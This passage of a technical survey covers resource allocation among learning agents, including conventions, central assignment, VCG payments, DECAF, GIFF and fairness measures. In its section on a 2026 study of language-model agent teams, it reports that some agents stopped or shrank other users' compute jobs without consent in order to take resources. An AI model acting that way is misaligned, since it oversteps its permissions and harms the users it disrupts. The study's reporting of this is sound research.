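| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The trained agents took turns less well than agents that moved at random, and with up to five agents they were close to a monopoly. Standard fairness scores didn't show this. With five agents, the lowest total reward was still 96% of the highest. Totals can be this close even if agents win in long streaks at different times or tie often. These scores also leave out any agent that got nothing.

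The agents in the table could see who had won the previous round, which is enough information for a rota in which each winner gives way to the next agent on a list. They didn't learn one, probably because an agent that gives way loses a reward now and benefits only several rounds later, if the others cooperate. Other agents in the study saw only positions. Every round starts from the same positions, so a fixed deterministic policy would produce the same winners each time, although Papadopoulos and colleagues say that these agents could have learned a rota too. A neural-network learner did no better in a test with three agents.

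In a related two-player experiment that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, human pairs sometimes settled into taking turns, and were more likely to do so when each player could see the other moving towards a reward before either had committed.

Two language models can each alternate between actions in a repeated game and still fail to take turns. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had pairs of Qwen or Granite models play ten rounds of four games. One was Snowdrift, in which two stranded drivers would each rather the other did the shovelling. Both agents switched action after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. In 88% of these Qwen pairs and 80% of these Granite pairs, the agents switched in step, so they both shovelled in one round and both waited in the next instead of dividing the work.

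### Teams with different conventions

Agents that train together can adopt any convention that works, and another team may adopt a different one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid one another by swerving. Some teams learn to swerve left and others right, so robots from two separately trained teams crash half the time.

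In the lever game, two players get a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine. Two players from different pairs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The other-play method trains each policy to work with a partner whose labels for the levers have been shuffled. The nine levers then look alike, so both players choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both identify.

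Other-play fails when two policies are equally good but incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues show this in a two-round game with two levers. Players earn 1 for matching and lose 1 for differing, and each sees the other's first move. If they happen to match in round one, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. A pair that shares either convention averages a total of 0.5 over the game, while a repeater paired with a switcher averages −0.5.

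The remedy from Treutlein and colleagues is a rule for choosing among equally good policies. Each player trains up to 32 policies, scores them all with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with fixed random weights that scored a record of play after the program had removed any dependence on labels. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the rule is optimal when players share an algorithm but no labels. In two small games, policies chosen this way from separate training runs worked together almost perfectly.

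They still consider this solution unsatisfactory. The scoring function is arbitrary, so agreeing on it in advance is much like agreeing on which lever to pull, which separate training was supposed to rule out. The function ranks whole policies, as Boutilier's order ranks actions. Treutlein and colleagues would let players share general ideas for an algorithm but not code or random seeds, though they admit that the line between the two is vague. A company that builds all the robots can install the same function in each, but rival companies would first have to agree on one.

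### Newcomers, idle agents and bullies

Newcomers can disrupt a convention even if they run the same program as the original agents. Cigler and Faltings started with a quarter of the agents and added the rest one by one. With a single channel, newcomers that at first tried to transmit in every slot ended up with about 4.5 times the original agents' share. Newcomers that at first claimed only a fair share of the slots ended up with about a fifth of the original agents' share. All the slots already have owners, so these newcomers collide in every slot they claim, while each owner collides in only a few of its own. The newcomers therefore back off far more often.

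Cigler and Faltings also replaced agents at random with new ones that had learned nothing. With 32 agents, one channel and *K* = 32 signal values, throughput fell to 37%, the level of random access, when each agent had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced per slot. With *K* = 160, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 was enough to cause the same drop. More signal values make the allocation fairer but give the agents more to relearn after each disruption. With 16 channels, a replacement disturbed only one channel at a time and did little harm. The method also coped well with errors in the signal until agents misread it in about one slot in ten.

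Changing demand weakens a convention too. If an agent has nothing to send in its slot, another will find the channel free and take it, and the owner has to compete for the slot when it needs it again. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026) studies players who are active only some of the time, and proves that even the best equilibrium among selfish players can be worse than central control by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose two players are each active 90% of the time, one channel gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.05, and a collision gives nothing. Sharing the good channel gives each player an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, more than the 0.045 from using the other channel alone. Both therefore stay on the good channel and average 0.18 in total, whereas using separate channels would give 0.945. This gap can grow as the players are active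 more often and the second channel gets worse, and it is small when the channels are about equally good.

Defectors do the most damage to these conventions. In Cigler and Faltings's scheme, an agent that never backs off drives away the current owner of a slot after 1/*p* collisions on average, and with one channel it can take every slot this way. ALMA has the same weakness, since an agent can act as if its loss from backing off were always 1. CA3NONY uses quotas to stop such agents.

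Self-interested agents can lose much of their payoff while competing to establish a convention. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems* (Cigler, 2013) analyses a "bourgeois" convention, in which identical agents compete at random and the first to win a resource keeps it permanently. The ratio of the best possible total payoff to the expected payoff under this convention has no upper limit, presumably because agents will compete for a long time to win a permanent prize. Under Cigler's "market" convention, agents pay to use a resource and a common signal lets them alternate, which reduces conflict and lowers the ratio.

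## Allocation by a central controller

Agents that learn a convention collide while learning it. A central controller can prevent collisions from the start by giving each agent an assignment before it moves.

### The assignment problem

Each agent *i* reports its Q-value $Q(o_i, a)$ for every action *a* open to it. The controller sets $x_i(a)$ to 1 if agent *i* gets action *a* and to 0 otherwise, and solves

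$$\max_{x} \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, Q(o_i, a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_i(a) = 1 \;\text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, c_k(a) \le R_k \;\text{ for every resource } k$$

The first constraint gives each agent exactly one action. In the second, $c_k(a)$ is the amount of resource *k* that action *a* uses, and $R_k$ is the amount available. Waiting counts as an action that uses nothing. In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) call this arrangement distributed evaluation with centralized allocation, because the agents compute the values and the controller only combines them.

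For the three robots, the best allocation puts A at charger 2 and B at charger 1 while C waits, for a total value of 17. Prices can be used to check this without listing the alternatives. Suppose charger 1 costs 6 and charger 2 costs 3. After paying, A would keep 4 from charger 1 and 5 from charger 2, so it prefers charger 2. B would keep 3 from charger 1 and lose 1 on charger 2, so it prefers charger 1. C would lose on charger 1 and break even on charger 2, so it can do no better than wait. At these prices, no allocation can leave the robots more than 5, 3 and 0, and the prices add up to 9, so the total value can't exceed 5 + 3 + 0 + 9 = 17. The Hungarian algorithm, which matches agents one-to-one with resources, adjusts numbers much like these prices until some allocation gives every agent its best option.

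The Hungarian algorithm can also serve other objectives. *DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) matches robots to tasks by maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the values, which favours evenness. Suppose robot P values two chargers at 10 and 6, and robot Q values them at 5 and 2. Maximising the plain total gives P the first charger, because 10 + 2 is more than 6 + 5. Maximising the sum of the logarithms with equal weights gives Q the first charger, because 6 × 5 is more than 10 × 2. Each robot gets exactly one task, so the controller can take the logarithms first and run the algorithm on the results.

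The allocation is only as good as the Q-values. A controller removes conflicts in the current step, but a Q-value also covers later steps, when other agents will again compete for the same resources. DECAF accounts for this in training by also solving the assignment problem for the next state. It then updates each Q-value using the action the controller would assign there, instead of the action with the agent's highest Q-value. An agent that usually loses a contest should therefore learn not to expect to win it.

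### What central control costs

Central allocation can require a lot of communication, because every agent reports a value for every option at every step. With 1,000 robots and 1,000 chargers, that is up to a million numbers per step. Robots could reduce this by reporting only their best few options, but the controller might then miss the best allocation.

The standard Hungarian algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents take about a thousand times as long. The problem gets much harder when one action uses several resources or one agent serves a group. In ridesharing, for example, a car can carry several passengers, so the controller has to consider groups of passengers as well as individuals. No known fast method always solves such problems exactly. *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (Qin and Pournaras, 2025) tested 40 agents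 with 32 possible plans each, or about 10<sup>60</sup> combinations, and allowed its central solver up to two hours to find the best one it could.

Central allocation delays the robots while they wait for the slowest report, the calculation and the reply. If each message takes 20 milliseconds, the delay is 40 milliseconds plus the calculation time, however many robots report at once. That is less than the 200 milliseconds ten robots need to choose one after another, but in a large fleet the calculation can take up most of the delay.

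If the controller stops, the robots have no assignments even though both chargers work. A lottery at each charger can serve as a fallback. Liu and colleagues use central assignments only during training, to shape the agents' rewards, because they consider it unrealistic to assume a view of the whole system. After training, each robot acts without a controller, using what it and its neighbours can sense. They report coordination close to the centralised result in simulation.

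An agent can gain by exaggerating, because the controller allocates according to the values that agents report. If C claims that charger 1 is worth 20 to it, the controller gives C charger 1 and A charger 2. C gains 4, and the real total falls from 17 to 12. Any claim above 9 would have the same effect.

The standard remedy, which economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each agent for what its presence costs the others:

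| Robot | Gets | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others with it | Payment | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Charger 2 (8) | 12 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| B | Charger 1 (9) | 13 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| C | Nothing | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Exaggerating no longer helps C. If it claimed 20, the others' total would fall from 17 to 8, so C would pay 9 for a charge worth 4. After paying, any agent is left with the total value to everyone minus an amount it can't influence. It therefore does best when the controller maximises the true total, which requires a true report.

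This works only if the agents care about the payments and the controller finds the exact optimum. With an approximate solver, agents can again gain by lying. The argument also covers only a single allocation, whereas robots that meet every day may accept a loss now to influence later allocations. Payments don't correct honest mistakes either. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and an agent that overestimates more than its rivals wins contests as a liar would. DECAF uses Double Deep Q-Learning, a variant that reduces this bias.

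### DECAF: learning values that include fairness

A controller that maximises the total never gives C a charge while the values stay the same. DECAF lets it weigh the total against evenness by aiming for the largest value of

$$(1-\beta)\,U + \beta F$$

where *U* is the total reward of all agents, *F* is a fairness score and β lies between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, *F* is minus the variance of the agents' accumulated rewards. To let agents learn how their own actions affect *F*, the program gives each a fairness reward

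$$\frac{1}{n}(z_i-\bar z)^2-\frac{1}{n}(z_i'-\bar z')^2$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the agent's accumulated reward before and after the step, and $\bar z$ and $\bar z'$ are the averages. An agent earns this reward by moving closer to the average, and it needs to know only its own total and the average to compute it.

Suppose three agents have 6, 3 and 0, and the third receives 3. The variance falls from 6 to 2. The third agent's fairness reward is 8/3 and the first agent's is 5/3. The second agent loses 1/3 because the average has moved away from it, even though it didn't cause the change. The three rewards add up to 4, the full reduction in variance.

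Kumar and Yeoh tested three ways of learning. Joint optimisation trains one estimator on the weighted sum of ordinary and fairness rewards, so each value of the weight β needs its own model. Split optimisation trains a separate estimator for each kind of reward and adds their estimates at run time. Fair-only optimisation keeps an existing value estimator and trains only the fairness estimator. With the last two, an operator can change β without retraining. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, if the estimates are perfect and only the current step counts, raising β in the split version never makes the chosen allocation less fair.

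They used five small environments:

- In Job, four agents on a grid compete for one square that pays a reward. JobAlloc is the same contest without the grid.
- In Plant, five agents collect combinations of three kinds of resource to build units.
- In Matthew, ten agents compete for three resources at a time, and each one an agent collects makes it bigger and faster, so early winners keep winning.
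- In BiasedDM, five agents compete for one resource per step, which is worth 0.2 to agent 1, 0.4 to agent 2 and so on.

The baselines were FEN, whose agents learn when to act greedily and when fairly, and SOTO, whose agents learn to maximise a measure of social welfare. Both methods assume that agents act on their own policies, so Kumar and Yeoh adapted them, for instance by letting agents choose in a random order from the remaining resources. The table shows total reward, with the variance in brackets, for split optimisation at one selected β and for the baselines.

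| Environment | DECAF, split | FEN | SOTO, Gini-based objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 88.6 (13.4) | 94.9 (1,683) | 80.6 (242) |
| JobAlloc | 95.8 (2.5) | 99.9 (1,840) | 90.9 (422) |
| Plant | 99.4 (6.8) | 13.3 (41.6) | 43.8 (49.9) |
| Matthew | 108.1 (1.3) | 47.4 (45.9) | 43.0 (3.3) |
| BiasedDM | 63.7 (0.003) | 60.0 (0.001) | 60.2 (0.002) |

In JobAlloc, FEN's variance is close to the 1,875 that would result if one agent held the job for 100 steps. Sharing the job almost equally reduced DECAF's reward by about four points. In Matthew, the joint version collected a total reward of 140 but with a variance of 27, which shows how much the more even allocation reduced reward.

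The large gaps in Plant and Matthew reflect more than the benefit of learning about fairness. The baselines weren't designed for capacity limits or trained to reduce variance, and agents choosing in random order can't plan an allocation together. A controller without a fairness term would probably have beaten the baselines on total reward too.

Fair-only optimisation sometimes did worse than the other two. Kumar and Yeoh think that a strong fairness weight leads the system into states that were not in the fixed value estimator's training data. In Matthew, three split models trained at different values of β were enough to cover nearly the whole range of trade-offs.

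### GIFF: adjusting values without training

GIFF, the framework in which Kumar and Yeoh describe their arbitrator, uses the agents' existing Q-values and needs no fairness training. It computes how much *F* would change if one agent's accumulated reward rose by the Q-value of an action and nothing else changed. The controller then solves the assignment problem as before, but replaces each Q-value with the sum of 1 − β times the Q-value and β times this fairness gain.

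Suppose A and B have each accumulated 20 so far and C has nothing, and *F* is again minus the variance. Giving C charger 1 has a fairness gain of 32, and giving B charger 1 has one of −58. The best allocation then depends on β as follows:

| β | Allocation | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.053 | A at charger 2, B at charger 1 | 17 |
| 0.053 to 0.130 | A at charger 2, C at charger 1 | 12 |
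| 0.130 to 0.170 | B at charger 2, C at charger 1 | 6 |
| Above 0.170 | C at charger 1, charger 2 idle | 4 |

Variance grows with the square of the rewards, so the variance penalty can outweigh the total reward even when β is small. The penalty also rises with any gain by an agent that is already ahead, which is why the controller eventually leaves a working charger idle.

Some fairness functions, such as the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, increase whenever any agent's reward increases. They don't reward idleness, but they also never give an agent a reason to hand over what it has. GIFF corrects for this by comparing the fairness gain from giving agent *i* a resource with the average gain from giving it to others who could use it, and multiplying the difference by how much *i* prefers the action to its worst option. A second weight, δ, sets the size of the correction.

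Kumar and Yeoh tested the correction on four agents that compete for one job over 100 steps. The holder must give up the job for a step before another agent can take it. The total is 100 if one agent keeps the job throughout and 50 if the agents swap constantly. The best even solution gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. With a logarithmic fairness function and δ of about 0.1, GIFF came close to that solution, but only after a search over values of β and δ. GIFF didn't need the length of the contest in advance.

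Each agent would need the others' Q-values to compute the correction exactly. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that each agent instead assume the others value a resource as it does. This would be a poor guess for the robots, since charger 2 is worth 8 to A and 2 to B. With this shortcut, agents don't need to share Q-values with each other, but they must still send their adjusted values to the controller.

In a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan using real morning requests, GIFF generally offered better trade-offs than SI, an earlier method built for ridesharing. As the fairness weight grew, a variant of SI that ignored negative incentives eventually made drivers' trips less even than they were with no adjustment, while GIFF stayed stable. For passengers, the SI variant did slightly better than basic GIFF, but the difference disappeared when GIFF also ignored negative incentives.

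A third test assigned households to four kinds of help to prevent homelessness. Kumar and Yeoh divided the households into groups in 38 ways, such as by race or family size, and tried to even out the groups' chances of becoming homeless again. GIFF cut the Gini coefficient by 60% for nine-tenths of these groupings, and did so more reliably than a version of SI that they had extended for the comparison.

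### Exchanging plans without a controller

Agents can also agree on an allocation by passing summaries to one another. Two recent methods build on EPOS, in which each agent starts with a list of possible plans. A household's plans might be different schedules for its appliances over a day. Each plan has a discomfort cost for the agent, and the sum of all the chosen plans has a cost for the system, such as a peak in electricity demand. The agents form a tree in which each has one parent and up to two children, and they repeat two phases:

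1. Starting from the bottom, each agent adds up the plans of its children's branches, picks the plan of its own that best balances its discomfort against the system's cost, and sends the new sum to its parent.
2. Starting from the top, each agent tells its children the total for the whole system and whether it accepts their changes. A child whose change its parent rejects returns to its previous plan.

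Messages stay the same size however many agents there are, because they contain sums instead of individual plans. The agent at the top of the tree has more influence than the others but doesn't see everyone's options. If an agent fails, its branch loses contact with the rest until the tree is repaired.

Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, added fairness to this procedure. They measure unfairness as the standard deviation of the agents' discomfort costs, which seems to require everyone's cost. In fact, it needs only the number of agents *N*, the sum of the costs *k* and the sum of their squares *K*:

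$$U=\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}-\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2}$$

For three agents with costs of 1, 2 and 3, the sum of costs *k* is 6 and the sum of squared costs *K* is 14, so the standard deviation is about 0.82. Jain's index is *k*²/(*NK*), or about 0.86. The agents already passed the sum of costs up the tree, so the method adds one number to existing messages and requires no new messages.

Nikolić and colleagues tested a method that works without a central controller, using 1,000 agents on an artificial dataset and on data about electricity use and bicycle sharing. The objective values settled within 35 rounds. Optimising for both efficiency and fairness cut unfairness sharply for electricity but hardly changed it for bicycles, where discomfort was already evenly spread. They compared different weightings of the objectives but didn't compare the agents' solution with a central optimum, so the experiments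 don't measure how much worse the results are without a controller.

Qin and Pournaras provide that comparison with Hierarchical Reinforcement and Collective Learning (HRCL), which adds a learned policy above the exchange of plans. Before each exchange, an agent's policy picks a group of plans to consider and sets how selfish the agent will be. In the basic test, 40 agents had to make their combined plans match a wave-shaped target over 16 periods, and any mismatch in one period carried over to the next. Performance was measured as a cost, so lower is better.

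| Method | Combined cost | Compared with the central solver |
|---|---|---|
| Central solver | 0.232 | |
| Exchange of plans alone (EPOS) | 0.266 | 14% higher |
| Reinforcement learning alone (MAPPO) | 0.273 | 18% higher |
| HRCL | 0.186 | 20% lower |
| Each agent takes its most comfortable plan | 0.466 | 101% higher |

HRCL's advantage over the central solver comes from planning ahead. The solver picked the best combination it could find in each period without learning how that choice would affect later periods, while HRCL learned to accept worse results early on. Comparing the solver with EPOS is closer to a test of central control, since neither learns to look ahead and HRCL's training uses a central critic. In that comparison, EPOS's exchange of plans had a 14% higher cost.

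The same foresight helped a simulated swarm of 16 drones count vehicles in Munich. They learned to fly towards areas where traffic would soon build up and detected 67% of vehicles, compared with 30% for EPOS.

These methods suit mild conflicts, where each extra user makes things a little worse for everyone. They can still let two robots plan to use the same charger, so a designer would have to add a large penalty for that or a tie-breaking rule at the charger.

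### One coordinator or one agent per user

Language-model agents rarely have numerical values to report. They have requests in ordinary language, and often each works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user, the coordinator, with teams in which each user had their own agent. Some teams could send messages and others, the silent teams, couldn't. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

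- In the compute environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of output tokens that can't cover all their jobs. In one scenario, four people have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically, so agents that do nothing let the budget run out on work that may never finish.
- In the merge queue, four users each want a software fix tested and merged before a release freeze, but the one or two test machines can't handle all four in time.
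- In the clinic, patients with urgent needs call a fully booked practice. An agent has to move a routine appointment, give the slot to the urgent patient and rebook the person it moved.
- In the personal assistant environment, 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a request that affects the others.

The table shows results for teams that could communicate. The first two rows give the value delivered as a percentage of the best possible, and the others give success rates.

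| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Personal assistant | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did far worse with the compute budget, at 7% and 2%. Even the coordinators, who could see every request, fell well short of the optimum there. Paliskara and colleagues could compute the optimum because they had assigned each job a number, while the agents had only the users' descriptions of how much each job mattered.

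Larger teams did worse with the compute budget partly because a smaller share of their agents took any action. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of 16. Some agents took resources by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet agents 0.59 times, and Opus agents never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

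In the merge queue, tests and merges normally run first come, first served. The teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs of merged fixes, compared with 50% expected from a random order. The coordinators did so in 97% to 100% of pairs.

In the clinic, when each patient explained everything in one call, three of the five models' teams came within about five points of their coordinators. When the facts arrived over several calls, every team fell behind, and GPT-5.6-sol had the largest gap, with its team at 57% and its coordinator at 93%. Messages didn't help most teams. On matched runs, silent Opus teams booked 81.0% of urgent patients successfully, against 69.5% for those that could talk, presumably because all the agents could already read the same calendar and patient notes. The researchers had also screened the scenarios to ensure a Sonnet coordinator could do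 well on them, which favours the coordinator in this environment.

A team can also use more tokens. Communicating Opus teams used about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through 74 of the scenarios, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

### Seeing every request and deciding alone

Unlike a team, a coordinator has all the requests in one place, and nobody else can undo its choices. Paliskara and colleagues' attempts to repair the teams suggest that the coordinator's advantage comes mostly from having all the requests in one place.

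The personal assistant environment has the clearest test. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked for two plain side dishes so that the others can eat well within a $92 limit. Across the scenarios, the agent that placed the final order had been sent such a request 94% to 99% of the time, but had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. It honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message arrived before the order, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't.

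The researchers then reran the failed attempts. With Opus, 46% of plain reruns honoured the request, compared with 47% when only a lead agent could place the order and 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Sonnet, the same block raised the rate from 30% to 62%, while letting only a lead agent place the order made no difference.

In the merge queue, agents had no shared ranking. The table shows the value merged in the hardest scenario, which had only one test machine, as a percentage of the best plan's value. Most of the rows with an order are based on five runs or fewer.

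| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, with a lead | 45% | 67% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last fix, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| Team told the order, with a lead who drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without telling it what mattered made both teams worse. Opus agents that knew the order did better without a lead, and Sonnet agents had to be told explicitly that the last fix was out. Averaged over all three scenarios, the arrangement in the last row reached 97% for both models, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators.

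A lead helped more with the compute budget, where it improved on the leaderless team at every size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, its team beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. This held both when only the lead could change jobs and when it could only advise, so the team needed someone to set priorities but didn't need to give one agent sole control.

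These comparisons favor the teams, however. The coordinator's instructions ended by asking it to do its best for everyone, while the lead was told not to aim for equal shares. The coordinator in the merge queue also didn't get the order of priority. A coordinator with the same guidance might have kept its advantage, but the study didn't include one.

In the clinic, too, the teams' largest problem was neither missing information nor conflicting decisions. In 80% of the cases where Opus teams failed a patient whose facts came in over several calls, some agent had all of those facts by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When they were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts that came from another caller, and book before ending the call, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet. The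 coordinators, without those instructions, reached 84.3% with Opus and 74.2% with Sonnet.

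## Fairness and selfish agents

A controller that maximises total value also determines how that value is divided among the agents, as does every tie-breaking rule. Suppose four agents all claim the same unit in each of 100 rounds, the unit is worth 1 to whichever agent gets it, and conflicts waste nothing. Every rule then delivers 100 units, but the agents' shares differ widely from rule to rule.

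| Rule | Units per agent | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 25 each | 1 |
| Lottery in every round | 25 on average, standard deviation 4.3 | about 0.97 |
| First come, first served, if one agent is first in 70 rounds and the others in 10 each | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.48 |
| Fixed ranking | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Under the lottery, each agent wins a round with probability 1/4. Its total therefore averages 25, with a variance of 100 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 18.75 and a standard deviation of about 4.3. The square of its total averages 25² + 18.75 = 643.75, so Jain's index comes to about

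$$J \approx \frac{100^2}{4 \times (4 \times 643.75)} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}300} \approx 0.97$$

On average, the luckiest agent finishes about ten units ahead of the unluckiest. The lottery is much less even over short periods. After four rounds, each agent has a 32% chance of having won nothing, and the index averages 0.62.

First come, first served can score anywhere from 0.25 to 1 for fairness, depending on the agents' speed and position. In one experiment in Perolat and colleagues' simulated orchard, only one of the twelve learners could temporarily knock others out of the game. That agent took over a small territory and collected more apples than the rest. In other runs, inequality rose on maps with regions that agents could defend.

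Now suppose the four agents draw one ranking at random before the first round and keep it. The draw is fair ex ante because each agent's expected total is 25 units, as under the repeated lottery. It is not fair ex post because one agent ends up with 100 units and the others with none.

Jain's index doesn't show how the losing agents fare either. Nguyen, Pham and Le (2026) object that single scores like this can rate very different treatment of agents as equally fair. For example, totals of 50, 50, 0 and 0 score 0.50, and so do totals of 68, 11, 11 and 10, where every agent gets something.

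### Equal amounts and equal need

Equal amounts are a poor goal if the agents don't always need the unit. Suppose each of the four independently needs it in a random quarter of the rounds and has no use for it otherwise. Rotation gives each agent 25 units, but the agent needs only about a quarter of them when they arrive, so only about 25 of the 100 units are useful. If the rule considers only agents that ask, and they ask only when they need the unit, it is useful whenever at least one agent needs it, which happens in 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, of rounds.

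Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, study a rule that gives each unit to the claimant that has won least often so far. Like rotation, this worst-off-first rule gives four agents 25 units each when all of them always claim, but it skips agents that don't ask. If some agents are entitled to more than others, the rule divides each agent's wins by its fair share before comparing them. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, consider the same distinction between equal and fair shares for learning agents that aren't alike.

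Agents could still ask for units they hardly need. Under worst-off-first, however, each win lowers an agent's priority later, and an agent that asks sensibly has a guarantee that holds whatever the others do. The benchmark is the agent's ideal utility, which is what it would get without any competition if it could win only its fair share of rounds. For an agent with a quarter share, the argument runs as follows:

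1. Call a round blocked if the agent would not get the unit even if it asked. Because the rule favours agents with few wins, there are at most about three blocked rounds for every round the agent wins.
2. The agent asks only in the quarter of rounds when the unit is worth most to it. If it wins a fraction *w* of all rounds, at most 3*w* are blocked, and it wins a quarter of the rest. So *w* is at least (1 − 3*w*)/4.
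3. This gives *w* ≥ 1/7, which is 4/7, or 57%, of the quarter it would ideally win.

With very small shares, the guarantee falls to half of an agent's ideal. No rule could promise every agent more than about 63% for all patterns of need, because agents sometimes need the unit in the same round. If *n* agents each independently need it in 1/*n* of rounds, at least one agent needs it in only 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> of them, which is about 63% for large *n*. The same formula applies to agents that pick resources at random. Much better guarantees are possible when needs vary smoothly. For example, an agent with a 1/200 share and evenly spread values can secure 90% of its ideal by asking in its best 10% of rounds. The guarantee is worse when needs are predictable, because rivals can time their claims to block the rounds that matter most to the agent.

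Because the rule counts past allocations, it can also disadvantage an agent that never took more than its share. Suppose that in the first 40 rounds only agent A needs the unit, and only in ten of them, while in the last 60 rounds all four agents always need it. After A gets its ten early units, the rule serves only the other three until they have ten each, which takes 30 rounds. The last 30 units are split evenly, so everyone finishes with 17 or 18. If A had owned a quarter of the rounds, it could have had 10 + 15 = 25.

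In *Credit Fairness* (2026), simulations on recorded demand found that worst-off-first had a violation rate of 35.8% on this test, although the lowest agent still got about 96% of what its own share would have given it. A version that compared agents only within the current round had no violations.

### Training agents to share

If nothing at the resource keeps count, the agents themselves have to leave units for one another. Training on total reward doesn't teach them to. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, associate it with unfair "leader-follower" arrangements. The usual alternative is a welfare function, which turns all the agents' payoffs into one score for training to raise. A common choice is the generalized Gini function, which economists devised to measure income inequality:

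$$G_w(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the smallest payoff and $u_{(n)}$ the largest, so the poorest agent counts most. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, rotation scores 25 × 15/16 = 23.4 in the four-agent case. A lottery that gives 20, 24, 27 and 29 units scores 21.2, and a fixed ranking scores 100/16 = 6.25. Moving a unit from a richer agent to a poorer one raises the score if the gap between them is more than one unit, and so does any gain that leaves no other agent worse off. Equal weights would turn the score into the plain total, and putting all the weight on $w_1$ would count only the poorest agent.

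*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) brought this function into deep reinforcement learning, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, had earlier given each agent its own fairness reward. Their method, FEN, pays agent *i*

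$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + \left|\,u_i/\bar u - 1\,\right|}$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's average reward so far, $\bar u$ is the average over all agents, *c* is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small number, 0.1 in their tests. The top of the fraction rewards full use of the resource. The bottom punishes any distance from the average, above or below. If four agents keep one resource busy all the time, $\bar u$ is 0.25 and *c* is 1. An agent exactly at the average then gets 2.5, an agent that has had nothing gets 0.23, and an agent that has held the resource throughout gets 0.08. The monopolist gains by letting go.

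A single policy had trouble learning both goals, so each FEN agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's ordinary reward. Training pushes the other three towards varied behaviour that keeps the agent away from the resource. Agents can estimate $\bar u$ by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'.

In Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling test, which Kumar and Yeoh reused as Job, agents compete for one square. The test is close to the four-agent case.

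| Method | Time the square is in use | Smallest and largest share of time | Jain's index, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 96% | 0 and 0.88 | 0.35 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.18 and 0.28 | 0.98 |
| FEN without the hierarchy | 57% | 0.10 and 0.18 | 0.96 |

The last column is converted from the paper's own measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean. FEN left the square unused some of the time, which is unavoidable when agents share it by walking on and off. A single learned policy that controlled all four agents did worse than separate policies, using the square 61% of the time at best. A central controller that has to learn coordination from scratch therefore differs from one that solves the assignment problem directly.

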